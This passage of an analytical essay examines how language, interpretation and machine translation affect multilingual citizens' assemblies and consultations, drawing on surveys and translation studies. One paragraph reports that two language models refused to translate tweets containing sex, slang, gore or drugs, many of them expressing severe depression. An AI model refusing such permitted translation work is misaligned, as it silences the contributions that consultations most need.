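Pope notes that machine translation was worse for less widely spoken languages. An Estonian interpreter told him of a system that had translated "foot and mouth disease" as "football and infantry". That error wouldn't mislead anyone for long, but the panel's subject, fairness between generations, was a more likely source of confusion. The usual German term, *Generationengerechtigkeit*, literally means "justice between generations". If Wierzbicka is right that "fair" has no exact equivalent in other languages, members were discussing slightly different questions from the start. Pope doesn't report anyone raising this.

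Pope's overall view is very favourable. Most members felt that others had heard them, and almost everyone he met said they had changed their mind about something. But a Portuguese member said she sometimes felt tense when her point didn't get across or when things were "getting lost in translation". A German said he was embarrassed by how easily German concerns got discussed, since Germans were the largest language group. Pope is an adviser to DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, and the interpreters he quotes were partly assessing their own work. He was also describing a visit and didn't set out to test whether members had understood one another.

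### Luxembourg's two national assemblies

Luxembourg has three official languages and many foreign residents, and its citizens' assemblies have handled language in very different ways. The first national assembly, the Biergerkommitee Lëtzebuerg 2050, met in 2021 to discuss how the country could become carbon neutral. Members could speak Luxembourgish, French or German, but there was no translation, so they had to understand all three. The Klima Biergerrot, a climate assembly in 2022, used Luxembourgish, French and English, and members needed to know only one of them. The table also includes a later assembly in the city of Esch-sur-Alzette.

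| | Biergerkommitee, 2021 | Klima Biergerrot, 2022 | Esch-sur-Alzette, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 60, plus 40 substitutes | 40 |
| Main languages | Luxembourgish, French, German | Luxembourgish, French, English | French, English, Luxembourgish |
| Language requirement | Understand all three | Speak one of the three | No single working language |
| Help in full sessions | None | Interpreters | Interpreters |
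| Small groups | Mixed languages | By language in person, by topic online | Mixed at first, then by language |

Verhasselt surveyed the Biergerkommitee's members and interviewed five of them, including one who had left. Survey respondents rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Their average was 4.77 for feeling at ease with several languages, 1.23 for having hesitated to speak because of language, and 1.46 for having felt excluded by it.

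These averages come from very few people. The percentages for related questions fit 13 respondents out of 29 members. If 13 people answered the question about exclusion, the published average and standard deviation (0.97) are possible only if ten people chose 1 and one each chose 2, 3 and 4. So one person probably felt somewhat excluded. The other 16 members may have been just as content as those who replied, but anyone who struggled with the languages may have been less likely to fill in the survey.

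The interviews and written comments help explain why most respondents were at ease. Members could present an idea in the language they spoke best, and others translated when someone got stuck. One member said jargon caused more difficulty than the mixture of languages. Eleven of the 13 respondents said they would not have wanted simultaneous translation. Yet nine felt one language had been dominant, and some of them named a language they were weaker in.

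Letting people speak without translation helps with value-laden terms because listeners hear the word the speaker chose. A listener who hears *mo* may misunderstand it, but she can ask about it. This only works if the listeners know the language well. Luxembourg is unusually suited to it, since most residents speak several languages and Luxembourgish is close to German.

The requirement also determined who could answer the survey. Portuguese is the main language of 15.4% of Luxembourg's residents, and a Portuguese speaker who understood French but no German could not have joined. One member said that the rule had kept people out, although it let those inside take part. Both assemblies had too many highly educated people and too many Luxembourgish nationals, and the imbalance was greater in the Biergerkommitee, perhaps partly because it was small. Verhasselt (2026), in the journal article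 *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly*, again finds that members of the same assembly thought well of the discussion but saw that its languages might limit participation.

The Klima Biergerrot could admit more people because it had money for interpreters. At its five working weekends, interpreters translated the full sessions, and members then split into one French-speaking, one English-speaking and two Luxembourgish-speaking groups. Over the summer, members formed new groups by topic and met online without interpreters or professional moderators.

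Verhasselt asked members several times whether an assembly like theirs could work in a multilingual country, scoring the most positive answer as 5. Among those who gave an opinion in all three of the surveys she compared, the average rose by 1.1 points after the in-person weekends and fell by 1.0 after the summer online. The online format may have caused the fall, but the online phase also no longer had the interpreters, moderators or language groups, so the surveys can't show which change was responsible.

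The lack of interpreters may not explain the difficulties over the summer, since only about 10% of respondents said they would have liked simultaneous translation during that period and about 65% said they would not. However, the members who found the summer hardest may not have replied. The response rate fell from 75% in the first survey to 54% in the last.

These surveys measured opinions about multilingual assemblies in general, so they are only indirect evidence of who felt able to speak in this one. In *Deliberative democracy amidst the Tower of Babel*, a summary of her dissertation, Verhasselt (2026) concludes from the two cases that looser language requirements can bring in more people but need adequate resources, while strict ones may exclude people who don't speak the dominant languages.

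### Software at the table in Esch-sur-Alzette

Organisers in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, added software to this mixture in 2026. They sent 10,000 invitations in five languages and brought together 40 residents to discuss the city's future. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026) wrote their account, *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country*, while the assembly was still under way. They work for DemocracyNext, which helped to design the assembly, so their account is not an independent evaluation.

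The facilitators first mixed languages at each table, planning to translate for one another with the members' help. But constant translation slowed the conversation, and some people hesitated to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped people by language, and members who spoke several could move between tables. A woman who spoke Turkish joined the French-speaking groups, with her husband interpreting.

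The mixed tables failed in Esch, while the Biergerkommitee had managed without translation. The Biergerkommitee had selected people who could already understand one another, and Esch had not, which probably explains the difference. An organiser who copied the Biergerkommitee's format without its language requirement could expect a result like that of Esch's first session.

At each table in Esch, a phone ran a program called Dembrane, which transcribed the discussion and produced an analysis of it. Members checked the analysis with their facilitator and could correct any mistakes in it. Dembrane could then translate the analysis for the other tables. One facilitator who spoke no French could immediately read in English what the French-speaking groups had discussed.

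The members' check is valuable because the people who spoke are the best judges of what they meant. But MacDonald-Nelson and Terry describe it as a check on the analysis, and mention no similar check on the translation that followed. Members at one table could confirm that the program had recorded *mo* correctly, and members at the next table could still see it translated as "fair".

Grouping people by language also moves the translation problem from within tables to between them. Members of one table can discuss the difference between *ta* and *mo* at length, but the other tables get only a translated summary, which may reduce a long discussion to one sentence. The facilitators thought the software helped a great deal, and it clearly reduced their note-taking, but they don't seem to have tested whether it conveyed the members' moral distinctions from one table to another.

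### Translators who intervene

Interpreters usually try to convey what people say without affecting who gets heard. The sociologist Nicole Doerr has studied translators who also affected who got heard. Much of her research concerns the European Social Forum, a series of meetings of social movements, trade unions and NGOs held between 2002 and 2010.

From 2003 to 2006, about 10% of the Forum's participants spoke no English, and meetings relied on interpretation. *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* summarises one researcher's findings on these meetings. Discussion took longer, listening took more effort, and organisers prepared carefully so that they knew everyone's position. Most participants thought these meetings more inclusive and transparent than the national meetings they also attended. Marginalised groups such as migrants found it easier to have their say.

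In *Political Translation* (2018), Doerr argues that slowness was not the only reason. Some activists acted as what she calls political translators. When a more powerful group ignored a weaker group's requests, they pressed the meeting to address them. They were correcting unequal influence, which can persist even when everyone understands every word. Doerr also found such translators in grassroots politics in the United States, so her argument doesn't rest on the Forum alone.

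Her findings about slowness seem to apply beyond activist meetings. Members of the Conference's panels complained of "listening fatigue", and an interpreter Pope met said that interpretation stops people from interrupting, so they have to hear a speaker out. But the European meetings also had stricter procedures and more preparation than the national ones, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the translators.

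It is harder to say whether political translation would work in an official assembly. The Forum's participants had chosen to come, and most believed in including weaker groups, so a translator who said a meeting had ignored the migrants could appeal to a shared principle. Randomly selected citizens might see the same intervention as taking sides. Professional interpreters also have less freedom to intervene. One who has worked in the European Parliament told Pope that her job there was to reproduce exactly what people said, however unpleasant.

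Moderators may be able to do some of this work instead. Members of the Biergerkommitee praised their main moderator for keeping a balance between the languages. Doerr describes a stronger intervention, since a moderator can give everyone a turn without insisting that anyone respond to what they say. Accountability is a problem in both cases, because someone who decides which contributions a meeting has neglected has considerable power over it, and the other participants may not speak the language needed to check her judgement.

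However, the idea is promising for flattening. An interpreter is often the only person in the room who has heard *mo* and had to translate it as "fair". If she may interrupt, she can tell the group that the speaker used a different word a minute ago. On a platform that translates automatically, nobody has this role unless the designers add it. Doerr's cases show that translators can win attention for people whom other participants have ignored. They provide less evidence that translators can restore a lost distinction, because it is easier to notice that participants have ignored someone than that they have misunderstood her.

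### What researchers measured

Coders at Europolis judged how well people justified their claims and whether they respected one another. Verhasselt surveyed members about how freely they had spoken and what they thought of the arrangements. None of the studies discussed here systematically compared what speakers meant by a moral term with what listeners understood, so they provide no estimate of how often translation loses a moral concept.

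High satisfaction doesn't show that members understood the same thing. They can report difficulty following the discussion, but a fluent mistranslation causes no difficulty. In the Biergerkommitee, the average score for having trouble understanding information because of language was only 1.46. This is good evidence that people could follow, but it can't show that they all understood a word like "just" in the same way.

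People can also prefer language arrangements that don't serve their own interests. The observer of the Conference interviewed a woman from a rural area who had taken part in a different European discussion, held online with automatic interpretation. She thought it would have gone more smoothly in English only. When the observer asked about her English, she admitted that she couldn't have followed a discussion in English.

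The change from *égalité* to *émancipation* and the confusion over the welfare state are two examples from the Conference. The observer claims only that they show such problems occur. They aren't enough to estimate a rate, partly because the observer understood only English, French, Spanish and Portuguese without an interpreter. The observer could notice the altered word because it came back in French. If a Hungarian speaker's word had come back changed in Hungarian, the observer would have needed someone in the group to point it out. Bilingual listeners could better estimate the rate by checking each moral term in a sample of the Conference's recorded speeches against what the interpreter said.

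## How much moral meaning survives machine translation?

Researchers mostly test machine translation with automatic scores, which can cover tens of thousands of texts, because checking moral terms one at a time takes bilingual readers a lot of time. By these scores, a current language model can translate moral language well, at least between English and a language with plenty of training data. But most of the scores measure how similar two texts are or what they are about, so a translation that is still about fairness can score well even if it misrepresents what the author would accept as fair.

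### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) provides the best evidence that moral content survives. Skórski used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, for about $200. The posts cover everyday moral quarrels, American and French politics, protest movements and a hurricane. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts with moral foundations, five categories that psychologists use to sort moral content (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Many posts had no moral label.

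Skórski checked the translations in four ways. He began with embeddings, this time of whole sentences, from a program called LaBSE. Its developers trained it to give a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers. If we treat the lists for an English post and its Polish version as two arrows, *a* and *b*, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

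Arrows that point the same way score 1, while unrelated sentences score about 0.30. Many researchers treat 0.80 as the threshold for strong equivalence. The posts averaged 0.889, and about one in 20 scored below 0.79.

He then compared how the posts relate to one another in English and in Polish, using a table for each language that shows how similar each post is to every other post. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) applies the same cosine formula to the two tables after subtracting their averages. The CKA was 0.860, where 1 would mean that posts which resembled each other in English did so to the same degree in Polish.

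Next, a Claude Sonnet model judged about 200 translations from each of the ten sets of posts. It gave them an average of 8.9 out of 10 and found nothing wrong with 94.6%. Another 1.5% had real errors, such as broken grammar, untranslated passages or reversed meanings. At that rate, 15 of every 1,000 answers in a consultation would contain such an error.

Finally, Skórski trained simple classifiers to recognise each moral foundation in English and in Polish, and compared their accuracy using a measure called AUROC. For "care", for example, AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "care" score to a randomly chosen post with that label than to a randomly chosen post without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

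| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

For care on Reddit, the classifier would order 850 of 1,000 such pairs correctly in English and 843 in Polish. Most gaps between the two languages were between 0.01 and 0.02. The largest in any single set was 0.047, for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". Skórski also retrained a larger network end to end, and the gap was below 0.02 in the three cases he describes.

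This is very encouraging for someone who wants to train software to find appeals to loyalty in Polish, which is the use Skórski has in mind. His claim that his four methods are independent is weaker, because the similarity scores, the CKA and the main classifiers all use LaBSE embeddings, and Claude Sonnet both translated the posts and judged the translations.

The measures also rank the sets of posts differently. The hurricane tweets had the lowest average similarity of any set (0.843) but tied for the judge's highest mark (9.5). The five sets with the judge's lowest mark had an average similarity of 0.891, higher than the 0.876 average for the three sets with its highest mark. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to differences in quality.

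### Keeping the label and losing the distinction

Suppose the participant who distinguishes *ta* (equal shares) from *mo* (shares according to need) writes this about the AI tutor:

"A good tutor is *mo* with its time."

The English version reads, "A good tutor is fair with its time." An annotator would label both sentences "fairness". Skórski's judge assessed tone, slang, formatting and proper names, and the translation handles all four well. The sentences' embeddings would probably be close too.

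Another participant, who wants every pupil to get the same time, writes the same sentence with *ta*. Its English translation is identical. Two people who disagree about how the tutor should behave therefore appear to have made the same proposal, and this can happen without any of the four measures falling.

Write *L* for the moral foundation an annotator assigns and *v*, as before, for the participant's verdict on a policy. Here

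*L*(*ta*) = *L*(*mo*) = fairness, although *v*(*ta*) ≠ *v*(*mo*).

The classifiers test whether software can recover *L* from the translation. They would do equally well if every trace of *v* had gone.

Wierzbicka argues that Polish has no word for "fair", yet the fairness gap on Reddit was only 0.006, one of the smallest in the study. She and Skórski can both be right, because a Polish post about a man who pushed into a queue is recognisably about fairness whichever adjective the translator chooses.

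The direction of translation also matters. Skórski translated out of English, so the posts contained no distinctions that Polish makes and English lacks. Consultations that report in English have to translate into it, and his figures don't measure how much meaning is lost in that direction.

Skórski copied the labels for the Polish translations from the English posts instead of having Polish speakers label them, and he suggests that native speakers re-label a sample. This would help explain why authority has the largest gap. He attributes the gap to differences in how Polish speakers express authority, not to translation errors. But the Polish posts are all translations, so ordinary translation loss would produce the same gap.

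One of Skórski's examples shows a moral change that a label would miss. A Reddit user asks whether he was in the wrong for "sleeping with her to break them up". The Polish version is grammatically correct and keeps the topic, but it uses a much coarser verb for sex, so a Polish reader may think worse of the man before considering what he did.

### Finer labels and unreliable annotators

Graded labels should reveal more than five broad categories do. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of tweets. People had sorted one set into four levels of depression, and the other into three types of irony and a non-ironic group. Six systems, including Google Translate and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the tweets from English into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers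 settled unclear cases.

When Claude Sonnet 4 translated into Bengali, 82.6% of the "severe" tweets kept their label, but only 46.9% of the "mild" ones did. Irony based on an obvious clash survived in 65.3% of cases and irony about a situation in 25.2%. Among product reviews translated for comparison, about 90% of the positive and negative ones kept their labels, but fewer than half of the neutral ones did.

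Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation blurs fine distinctions in culturally sensitive subjects. However, some of the apparent loss could come from the models' labelling errors. The study compares people's labels for the English tweets with the models' labels for the translations, and doesn't report how accurately the models label the English. Tweets labelled "other irony" kept that label in at most 4% of cases, when random guessing among the four labels would give 25%, so the models probably used it very rarely in any language.

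In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated descriptions of emergencies into 29 languages and asked small open models to rate how urgent each one was. For one scenario, the ratings ranged from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language. They warn that a translation can look adequate and still distort urgency. But human annotators consistently rated the urgency of the same scenario as high, which suggests that much of the variation came from the models' ratings. If a consultation uses a model to sort translated answers, errors could arise in either the translation or the sorting, and organisers who see only the final category wouldn't know which.

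Kabir and colleagues avoid most of this problem when they compare two translation prompts, because the same annotators labelled both results. One prompt only asked for a translation. The other told the model to translate from the perspective of a local person with a given age, education and social class. Overall, this cultural prompt made the labels agree slightly less well with the originals. Native speakers noticed that it turned "I feel uneasy" into something like "this is driving me crazy", and "suicide" into "dark thoughts". It handled some slang better, avoiding insults that would have been far too strong in Bengali. Still, an organiser who tells a model to make contributions sound natural may be asking it to change the strength of the feelings they express.

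Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused to translate some tweets, mainly those with sexual content, aggressive slang, gore or drugs. About 60% of the depression tweets they refused came from the "severe" group. Sexual content was also contentious in OpenAI's study, so refusals like these could remove the contributions a consultation most needs.

### Errors that change a person's position

A participant would probably object more to a translation that reverses her position than to one that loses a nuance. In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) tested whether twelve multilingual models preserve a text's stance (its support for or opposition to something) when they translate it. None did so reliably in every language direction tested.

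They used McNemar's test, which considers only the texts whose stance changed. If *b* texts moved from support to opposition and *c* moved the other way, the test calculates

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose a platform translates 1,000 comments on whether an AI tutor should report cheating, and 500 of them support reporting. Translation makes 60 supporting comments read as opposed and 20 opposing comments read as supportive. McNemar's test gives (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, far above 3.84, the usual cut-off for a shift that chance would rarely produce.

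Shafiabadi and Yvon also used a two-proportion Z-test, which compares the overall share of support before and after translation. In this example, support falls from 50% to 46%, which gives a *z* of about 1.8, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. The Z-test is less sensitive here because it ignores which original belongs to which translation. Organisers who compare only the totals could miss a shift that they would have found by matching each comment with its translation.

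Both tests detect only systematic shifts, so they miss errors that cancel out. If 40 comments had changed in each direction, χ² would be zero, even though the platform would have misreported 80 people. This might not matter much in a poll, but in a deliberation other participants read those comments and reply to them.

The two researchers also tested their method on translations they had deliberately distorted by different amounts, and its results varied with the degree of distortion. They argue that standard translation scores don't measure this kind of change, because those scores reward similar wording and general adequacy. For example, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all of its words in place.

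### Better translations for the larger parties

Translation quality may also vary with a speaker's politics. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, studied European Parliament speeches that exist in 21 languages. Their test set has 23,386 sentences from 2011. They had five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, translate every sentence in all 420 possible directions, and compared the results with the Parliament's own translations.

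Each translation received two scores. One, a version of BLEU, counts the word sequences that the translation shares with the official one. The other, COMET, comes from a neural network trained to predict how people would rate the translation. Neither score can simply be averaged across all 420 translation directions, because a score of 30 into Finnish may mean something different from a score of 30 into Spanish.

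The researchers therefore used a Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. For each of the 420 translation directions, they ranked the Parliament's eight political groups by how well the model had translated their speeches. The worst-translated group got 0 points, the next got 1, and so on up to 7. They then averaged each group's points across all directions. The points in each ranking add up to 28, so if the model translated every group equally well, each would average about 3.5.

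| Political group | Average Borda points, lowest and highest result | BLEU score into English, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 0.34 to 1.41 | 39.76 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 4.77 to 5.82 | 41.59 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 1.06 to 3.81 | 39.90 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.51 to 5.26 | 41.12 |
| European People's Party | 4.41 to 6.72 | 41.31 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.02 to 4.32 | 40.07 |
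| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 2.84 to 4.49 | 41.54 |
| Members without a group | 0.79 to 2.40 | 39.78 |

The ranges cover all five models and both scores. The large centre-left and centre-right groups and the liberals did well throughout, while the United Left and members without a group did badly, so the results don't show a simple preference for one side of politics.

A Borda count ignores the size of the differences, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. A group that loses narrowly in every translation direction gets the same 0 as one whose speeches are translated into nonsense. When the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, translated into English, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The speech's language made more than eight times as much difference, with the same model scoring 48.7 from Spanish or Romanian and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

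Groups talk about different subjects, and some subjects are harder to translate. But when the researchers controlled for topic, using the Parliament's committees as a rough guide, a speaker's group still had an effect in most translation directions. Training data might explain this. Or outsiders may speak more colourfully and the official translators may have rendered their speeches more freely, in which case even a good machine translation would share fewer words with the official text.

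A sentence in the dataset shows how that could happen. An Austrian member says in German that there is freedom of the press in Europe. The official Swedish version uses two terms for freedom of the press, *tryckfrihet* and *pressfrihet*, and replaces "Europe" with "the EU". A machine translation that used one term and kept "Europe" would be closer to what he said and would get a lower score for it.

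The results also depend on the choice of score. The Greens came out near the middle by word overlap (3.4 to 3.8) but near the bottom by COMET (1.1 to 1.6). Lerner and Yvon want people to check the results on a smaller scale before anyone acts on them, but they still urge extreme caution about automatic translation in multilingual deliberations such as the Conference on the Future of Europe.

The study's largest model is small by current standards, but the pattern was almost the same at 8 billion parameters as at 70 billion, so larger models may not remove it. The study does not directly address moral concepts, but it gives some reason to worry about participants with unusual views, because translation systems favour probable wording.

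### Idioms, allusions and culture-specific terms

Several new benchmarks test the translation of expressions that depend on a particular culture. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) takes 500 such segments from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel, and finds that the leading models still translate them worse than human translators have. Automatic scores were unreliable for ranking the models and useless for telling good translations of individual segments from bad ones. Human ratings varied with the raters' expertise and the culture they had grown up in, so when an organiser has a native speaker approve a translation, it matters which language that person speaks natively.

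*From Words to Worlds* (2026) is broader, with over 7,900 examples of idioms, slang, literary allusions and culture-specific items. Both dedicated translation systems and language models made recurring errors on them that older benchmarks had not revealed.

For *Be My Cheese?* (2026), five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated translations by seven models. A model's grammatical accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it handled idioms, puns, holidays and culturally embedded concepts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 were more stable than the others, but all seven had trouble with figurative language.

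This helps explain how models can match professional translators in some tests and fall short in others. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes that GPT-4 equalled human translators at translating short English passages into Mandarin, but that such tests check literal accuracy.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to value-laden terms. Puns are hard to translate because they depend on sound, and allusions because the reader must know the source. *Mo* has neither problem. It is an ordinary word with a simple meaning that a model could explain in a sentence if asked. But mistranslating *mo* as "fair" may be harder to notice than botching an idiom, because the English sentence still reads normally, while a botched idiom usually looks odd.

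Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, come closer to measuring flattening. They found that both human and machine translation move a text's emotional vocabulary towards what is usual in the target language. Only machine translation narrowed the text's overall range of meaning, especially among epistemic words, which express knowledge or certainty. We would expect this if a system often translated several source words the same way. Losing epistemic words would matter in a deliberation, because people may be less likely to reply to "this is wrong" than to "I suspect this is wrong".

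### Languages with little training data

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four open systems on public health texts about COVID-19, translated between English and 30 other languages. Quality varied widely, and several systems scored below 15 on a version of BLEU for languages such as Ganda (spoken in Uganda) and Dari (Afghanistan). As a rule of thumb, the researchers take a score below 20 to mean that a translation has lost substantial information, so there is little point in asking whether these translations preserve moral nuance.

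The systems translated into English better than out of it. In a consultation, a Ganda speaker might therefore receive a badly garbled briefing while the organisers received a tolerable translation of her reply. The organisers would have little sign of the problem, except perhaps that her reply seemed to answer a different question.

Even in the better direction, translations may lose more meaning than they appear to. *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (2026) examines whether researchers can reuse datasets by translating them. The translations often had acceptable similarity scores, but a check of the implied meaning found substantial losses in many language pairs. The losses were much larger when the source language had little training data, especially when the two languages were distantly related.

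These findings are compatible. A model trained mostly on English writes good English, so its output can share many words with a reference translation even when it misses the meaning of the Ganda. The systems Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested were also open models that a charity or local government could afford to run, including a version of Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may well do better.

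### What similarity scores and back-translation miss

Doubts about embedding scores are older than current language models. *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (2020) examined a collection of 135 million sentence pairs in 1,620 language pairs, which a program called LASER had matched automatically. Many of the pairs differed in meaning in ways that LASER had not detected. Skórski's LaBSE is newer, but it was also built to recognise sentences that translate each other. Ignoring small differences helps it do this, so it may miss the difference between *ta* and *mo*.

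Back-translation can reveal some changes in meaning, because a person can compare the original words with those that come back. It did so by accident at the Conference on the Future of Europe, when *égalité* returned to French as *émancipation*. But it can miss other changes, because a word can return unchanged even when its meaning was lost on English readers.

Here *t* is again the translation into English, and *b* is the translation back. The check passes when *b*(*t*(*mo*)) = *mo*. Since *t*(*ta*) and *t*(*mo*) are both "fair", a system given only that word has to translate it back as either *ta* or *mo*, and it will tend to use the more common one. If 80 participants write *mo*, 20 write *ta*, and the system always turns "fair" into *mo*, the check passes for 80 contributions and fails for 20. The organisers then correct those 20 and trust the rest, even though all 100 reached English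 readers as "fair".

With more context, the original word can return for a better reason. If a participant writes "Pupils who struggle should get more help, because that is *mo*", the English version will describe the extra help as fair. The first half of the sentence is enough for the system to restore *mo* and for English readers to work out what she meant, so the check passes and nothing important is missing. "A good tutor is *mo* with its time" doesn't give the system or the readers this help, but the check still passes if *mo* is the more common word.

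If someone asks a chatbot to translate a text and then to translate it back in the same conversation, the model can copy the original wording, which is still in its context. A fair check needs a fresh conversation or a different system.

A better test would show English readers the translated sentence and ask whether its author would accept equal time for every pupil. If half the authors had written *ta* and half *mo*, readers who saw only "A good tutor is fair with its time" would be right half the time on average, no matter how high the translation's similarity score was. No published study seems to have tested current models on moral terms in this way.

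## What is lost when a model summarises contributions in many languages?

Even if a translation preserves everything a participant meant, her point may not reach the people who write the norm. A thousand people write more than any committee will read, so organisers have to reduce their answers to a page or two.

Organisers usually condense contributions in one of two ways. They can ask participants to vote on one another's statements and keep the most widely supported ones, or they can have a language model read everything and write a summary. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) favour AI-assisted deliberation in *Position*, and think models could replace the teams of facilitators who would otherwise read and sort contributions. They are warier of models that write the statement of agreement than of models that find agreement among statements people wrote.

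| Step | Voting on statements | Summary by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Organisers **translate** the question | Organisers **translate** the question |
| Answering | Participants write in their own languages | Participants write in their own languages |
| Reading | Software **translates** each statement for the other voters | The model reads the originals, or English **translations** of them |
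| Choosing | Participants vote, and software may estimate the votes they didn't cast | The model decides what to include |
| Publishing | Organisers **translate** the winning statements | The model writes in one language, **translating** as it goes |

When participants vote on statements, the statements are translated first, so translation can affect which ones win. A model that summarises from the originals translates and chooses in one step, so there are no translated statements for anyone to check.

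### How a statement could lose its votes

Suppose 100 people vote on rules for an AI tutor, and the organisers keep any statement with at least 60% support. One participant writes that the tutor should give more time to pupils who are struggling. Thirty voters share her language, and 90% of them agree. The other 70 read a translation. If it is accurate, 70% of them agree, and total support is 76%. If "pupils who are struggling" is translated as "weak pupils", which some voters find insulting, only 40% of them agree. Total support is then 55%, so the organisers drop the statement.

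Accurate translation: 0.9 × 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 27 + 49 = 76

Poor translation: 0.9 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 27 + 28 = 55

Support falls from 76% to 55% and the statement misses the threshold, although nobody has changed their mind about tutoring. It needed support from 33 of the 70 people who read the translation, or about 47%, to pass.

The same mistranslation does less damage to an author from a larger language group. If 70 voters shared her language and 30 read the poor translation, 63 of the first group and 12 of the second would support her statement, and it would pass easily with 75%.

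Konya and colleagues' work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a lowest-group score, which is the rate of agreement in the group that agrees least. This protects small groups from being outvoted, but it makes the result more sensitive to a bad translation into a small language. Suppose 80% of each language group would support an accurate version of a statement, but one group, with ten of the 100 voters, gets a poor translation that only 40% of them support. Overall support falls from 80% to 76%, while the lowest group's rate falls from 80% to 40%.

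This mechanism is an inference. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that participants voted on live translations that no human had reviewed, and that these may not always have conveyed the intended meaning. They did not measure whether mistranslation changed any votes. It probably changed some, since Shafiabadi and Yvon found that translation can turn support into opposition. But the 30-point drop in the example is invented, and the typical effect could be much smaller.

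Researchers could observe the effect of translation errors directly by randomly showing voters who read the same language either the machine translation or a version that a bilingual person had corrected. About 40 voters per version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 40%. Detecting smaller effects would require many more.

### Voting in Hebrew and Arabic

The peacebuilding process, which ran from April to July 2024, used both voting and model-written summaries. About 100 people took part in the separate Hebrew and Arabic rounds. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should be the one to begin without any gesture from the others. The two Palestinian groups followed.

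Each group named lines that its own members would not cross and lines that the other side must not cross. The limits one group set for the other often matched limits the other had set for itself. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza objected to calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do. The organisers passed such results between the groups to build trust before the joint round.

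About 120 people took part in that round, knowing they would read some statements through Google Translate. Each person could vote on only a sample of the statements, and software estimated the remaining votes from people's voting patterns. A vote against a bad translation could therefore influence the estimated votes of people who never saw it.

The organisers then looked for statements that appealed to all sides. Besides the lowest-group score, they used a formula from Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to choose which notes to show under posts. It predicts how person *p* will vote on statement *s*:

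*v*(*s*, *p*) ≈ *μ* + *i*(*p*) + *i*(*s*) + *f*(*p*) · *f*(*s*).

Here *μ* is how readily people agree in general, *i*(*p*) is how readily this person does, and *i*(*s*) is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The last term captures slant, and is positive when the person and the statement lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The organisers kept statements with high general appeal and little slant.

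In this process, a participant's language was a strong clue to which side they were on. If Google had mistranslated an Arabic statement into Hebrew, Arabic readers might have voted for it and Hebrew readers against it. The formula would have treated the statement as slanted, because a mistranslation and a real political disagreement produce the same pattern of votes.

Next, OpenAI's GPT-4 models merged the selected statements into a few collective ones, with instructions to preserve participants' own wording. Before the separate rounds, the organisers had tested whether to write these instructions and examples in English or in the participants' language. Native speakers compared the results without knowing which were which, and always preferred those produced with instructions and examples in their own language. The tests were small, but they suggest that English instructions can make a summary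 worse even when the statements and the summary are both in Hebrew or Arabic.

For the joint round, the model wrote each collective statement in three languages. Native speakers revised the versions so that they matched one another and the participants' statements. Then everyone voted again, this time without estimated votes. The native speakers' revisions could correct the wording of statements that had survived the first vote, but could not bring back a statement that had lost because of a bad live translation.

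In the end, at least 90% of every group supported each of the five demands to world leaders. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, and at least 92% of every group agreed with it. For five messages to people living in the region, the lowest level of agreement in any group ranged from 84% to 96%, depending on the message.

The message with 84% support was about ending occupation and settlement expansion. Its published English and Arabic versions use "demand", while the Hebrew uses the milder "call for". A demand for an international fund refers to a "comprehensive" solution in English and a "long-term" one in Hebrew, while the Arabic uses both words. The joint letter also has both words in English, so the organisers may have shortened the versions in their table of results. Support was so high that these differences probably didn't decide any result.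 They could matter later, because a diplomat might reasonably expect a comprehensive solution to settle issues that a long-term one leaves open.

Konya and colleagues also suspect that selecting statements by agreement favours bland ones, since people agree more easily on something abstract. "The tutor should be fair" could then get more agreement than a statement that explains the difference between *ta* (equal shares) and *mo* (shares according to need).

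### Summaries of European Parliament debates

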